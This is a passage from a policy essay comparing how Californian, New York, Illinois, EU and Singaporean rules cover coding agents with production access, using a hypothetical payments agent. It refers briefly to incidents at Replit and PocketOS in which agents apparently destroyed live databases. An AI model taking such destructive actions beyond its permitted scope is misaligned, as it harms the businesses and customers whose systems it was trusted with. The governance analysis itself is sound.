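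The laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't "materially contribute" to the harm. Every coding agent is a model combined with other software. In a case like PocketOS, the model's developer could blame the token or the hosting company's interface. New York's law expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

### Europe: a presumption and a list of criteria

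The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The ten thousand chips from the earlier example would reach this total in under 12 days. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the text as amended up to July 2026, still bases classification on high-impact capabilities.

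The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's benchmark results, "its level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". *Recital 111* adds the number of businesses and people who use it. The American definitions have no corresponding list, so California regulators can't bring a smaller model under SB 53 on the grounds that it has proved to be an unusually independent coding agent.

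The reference to tools is imprecise because each customer connects a model to different tools. The Commission could sensibly consider only the tools that a developer trains the model to use or supplies with it, such as a shell and a browser. Even if it designated a model partly because of tool use, the resulting duties would fall on the model's provider and would not change the customer's settings.

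The Act has no separate category for AI agents. In its published FAQ, the European Commission says the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover agents, and that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating a model. It calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk, and they can sign the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk, so a developer that follows it has to consider what its model might do with a shell and no supervision, as well as how it behaves as a chatbot. This assessment is more relevant to the accidents at Replit and PocketOS than a computing threshold is, but it covers the model in general and wouldn't show that PocketOS needed to replace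 its token.

The Act regulates some AI systems according to their use. Systems in sensitive areas such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure can be high-risk, and their providers then need a risk management system, logs and human oversight. A company would want much the same safeguards for an agent with production access. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had delayed these duties until December 2027 for the listed uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

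General software maintenance isn't one of the listed uses, so an agent that repairs a payments service probably isn't covered, even if it could take the service down. The critical infrastructure entry covers AI meant to serve as a safety component, which a coding agent usually isn't. A program that ranks job applicants, however, could be high-risk even if it can't change any files. Classifying systems by use is defensible in a law meant partly to protect people from unfair decisions, but it leaves access to live systems largely outside the high-risk rules.

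### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is for organisations that use agents as well as those that build them. It advises them to choose suitable tasks for agents, limit each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and decide in advance when a person must approve an action. It also recommends technical controls, such as testing agents before use and restricting them to approved services.

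For the payments company, this would mean deciding whether the agent needs a production key before debating how advanced its model is. The company would also have to choose which steps need approval, perhaps the release and any database migration, and let routine commits through without it.

The framework is voluntary, so ignoring it doesn't break any law. Its advice also leaves much to judgment. For example, "limit access" leaves unclear whether an agent that can push only to a side branch has little access, or a great deal because the branch shares a cache with the release job. But the people the framework is addressed to could answer that by looking at their own pipeline.

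### Two firms and one payments agent

Suppose a model developer with revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. An agent company with revenue of $800 million, which has never trained a model, connects the developer's model to its own harness. It sells the resulting agent to the payments company and sets it up there with a production key. The developer and the agent company both do business in all three states and in the EU.

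| Duty | Model developer | Agent company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (California now, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028) | Yes | No |
| Report on catastrophic risk from internal use (all three states) | Yes | No, even if agents write all its code |
| Report critical safety incidents (all three states) | Yes | No, though it may report one as a member of the public |
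| Pay for a yearly independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Yes | No |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk (EU) | Yes | No |
| Follow the EU rules for AI systems | For its own products | Yes, but the high-risk duties apply only if the intended use is on the EU's list |
| Limit the agent's access and set approval points (Singapore's framework) | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The agent company's $800 million in revenue doesn't change its status under the American state laws. Those laws use revenue only to separate large frontier developers from other frontier developers, and the company isn't a frontier developer.

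The disclosure section of New York's law requires statements only from large frontier developers. One clause seems broader because it sets out consequences for "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the agent company could be said to operate one. But the clause covers only disclosures that the section requires. The law doesn't define "large frontier model" either, so the broader wording looks like loose drafting. The Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act and could clarify the clause.

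If the agent causes a critical safety incident, these laws require the model developer to report it, but not the agent company or the payments company, whose logs hold the evidence and who could revoke the key. In California, the developer has 15 days from when it discovers the incident. In Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, and New York's rule is similar. If nobody tells the developer, the reporting period may never start.

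Some duties may affect the agent company indirectly. The developer must publish its model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and it could restrict unsupervised production access in its contracts. Customers may also ask the agent company more questions. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, written before the 2026 amendment, predicts that the law will affect most businesses mainly through vendor checks. Those checks may or may not cover an agent's credentials, depending on who writes the questionnaire.

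The agent company could also replace the developer's model with a small one of its own, trained with 10^24 operations. No frontier developer would then be involved, so none of the three state laws would apply to the agent, even though its production key would still work. If the company instead kept the large model and revoked the key, the risk to the payments service would fall sharply, but the developer's duties would stay the same.

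### Thresholds that are easy to check

Legislators had good reasons to accept this mismatch. A developer can work out before training whether the run will exceed 10^26 operations, and it knows last year's revenue. An agent's permissions can change in a minute, for example when an engineer chooses "always allow". A law that applied to anyone whose agent could change a live system would cover a florist who lets an agent update her website, and the regulator would have to inspect configurations at a vast number of businesses.

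The California legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also required the state's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the law's definitions, to consider how early a company can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether people outside the company can verify the answer. A definition based on access does badly on all three criteria.

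Developers often keep secret how much computing power they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it from chips, time and money. A model estimated at 3 × 10^26 operations is probably over a threshold of 10^26, but one estimated at 0.9 × 10^26 could be on either side. Revenue is easier to confirm, at least for companies that publish audited accounts.

Supporters can add that these laws were never meant to deal with deleted databases. Contracts, data protection rules and negligence law may already apply to a payments company that loses its customers' records, and the duties in the New York and Illinois laws are in addition to any others. It may be sensible to reserve special laws for disasters that a contract claim can't remedy.

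The threshold uses computing power as a proxy for danger, and that proxy may become less accurate. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so in a few years a model below the threshold could do what only models above it can do now. The California legislature acknowledged this, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

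A small firm could become dangerous through its access to customers' systems as well as through better training methods. One agent company might hold release credentials for hundreds of banks, and a single compromise, like the one at Cline, could reach all of them at once, even if the model involved were ordinary. The firm would resemble a critical supplier more than a frontier laboratory, and the three state laws would apply to it only if it had trained a frontier model.

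An access rule could exclude the florist by covering only agents that can change services many people depend on. It could require the operator to keep a list of the agents' credentials and the release jobs they can influence. An auditor could check that list against the actual settings, but the check would be out of date as soon as someone changed them. Financial and infrastructure regulators, who already supervise such services, might be better placed to enforce the rule than an office that receives reports from AI developers.

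California's Department of Technology must complete its first review of the state's definitions by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still describe the most advanced models and the best-resourced companies. It can recommend a different computing threshold or revenue figure, but it isn't required to consider what a model has permission to change.
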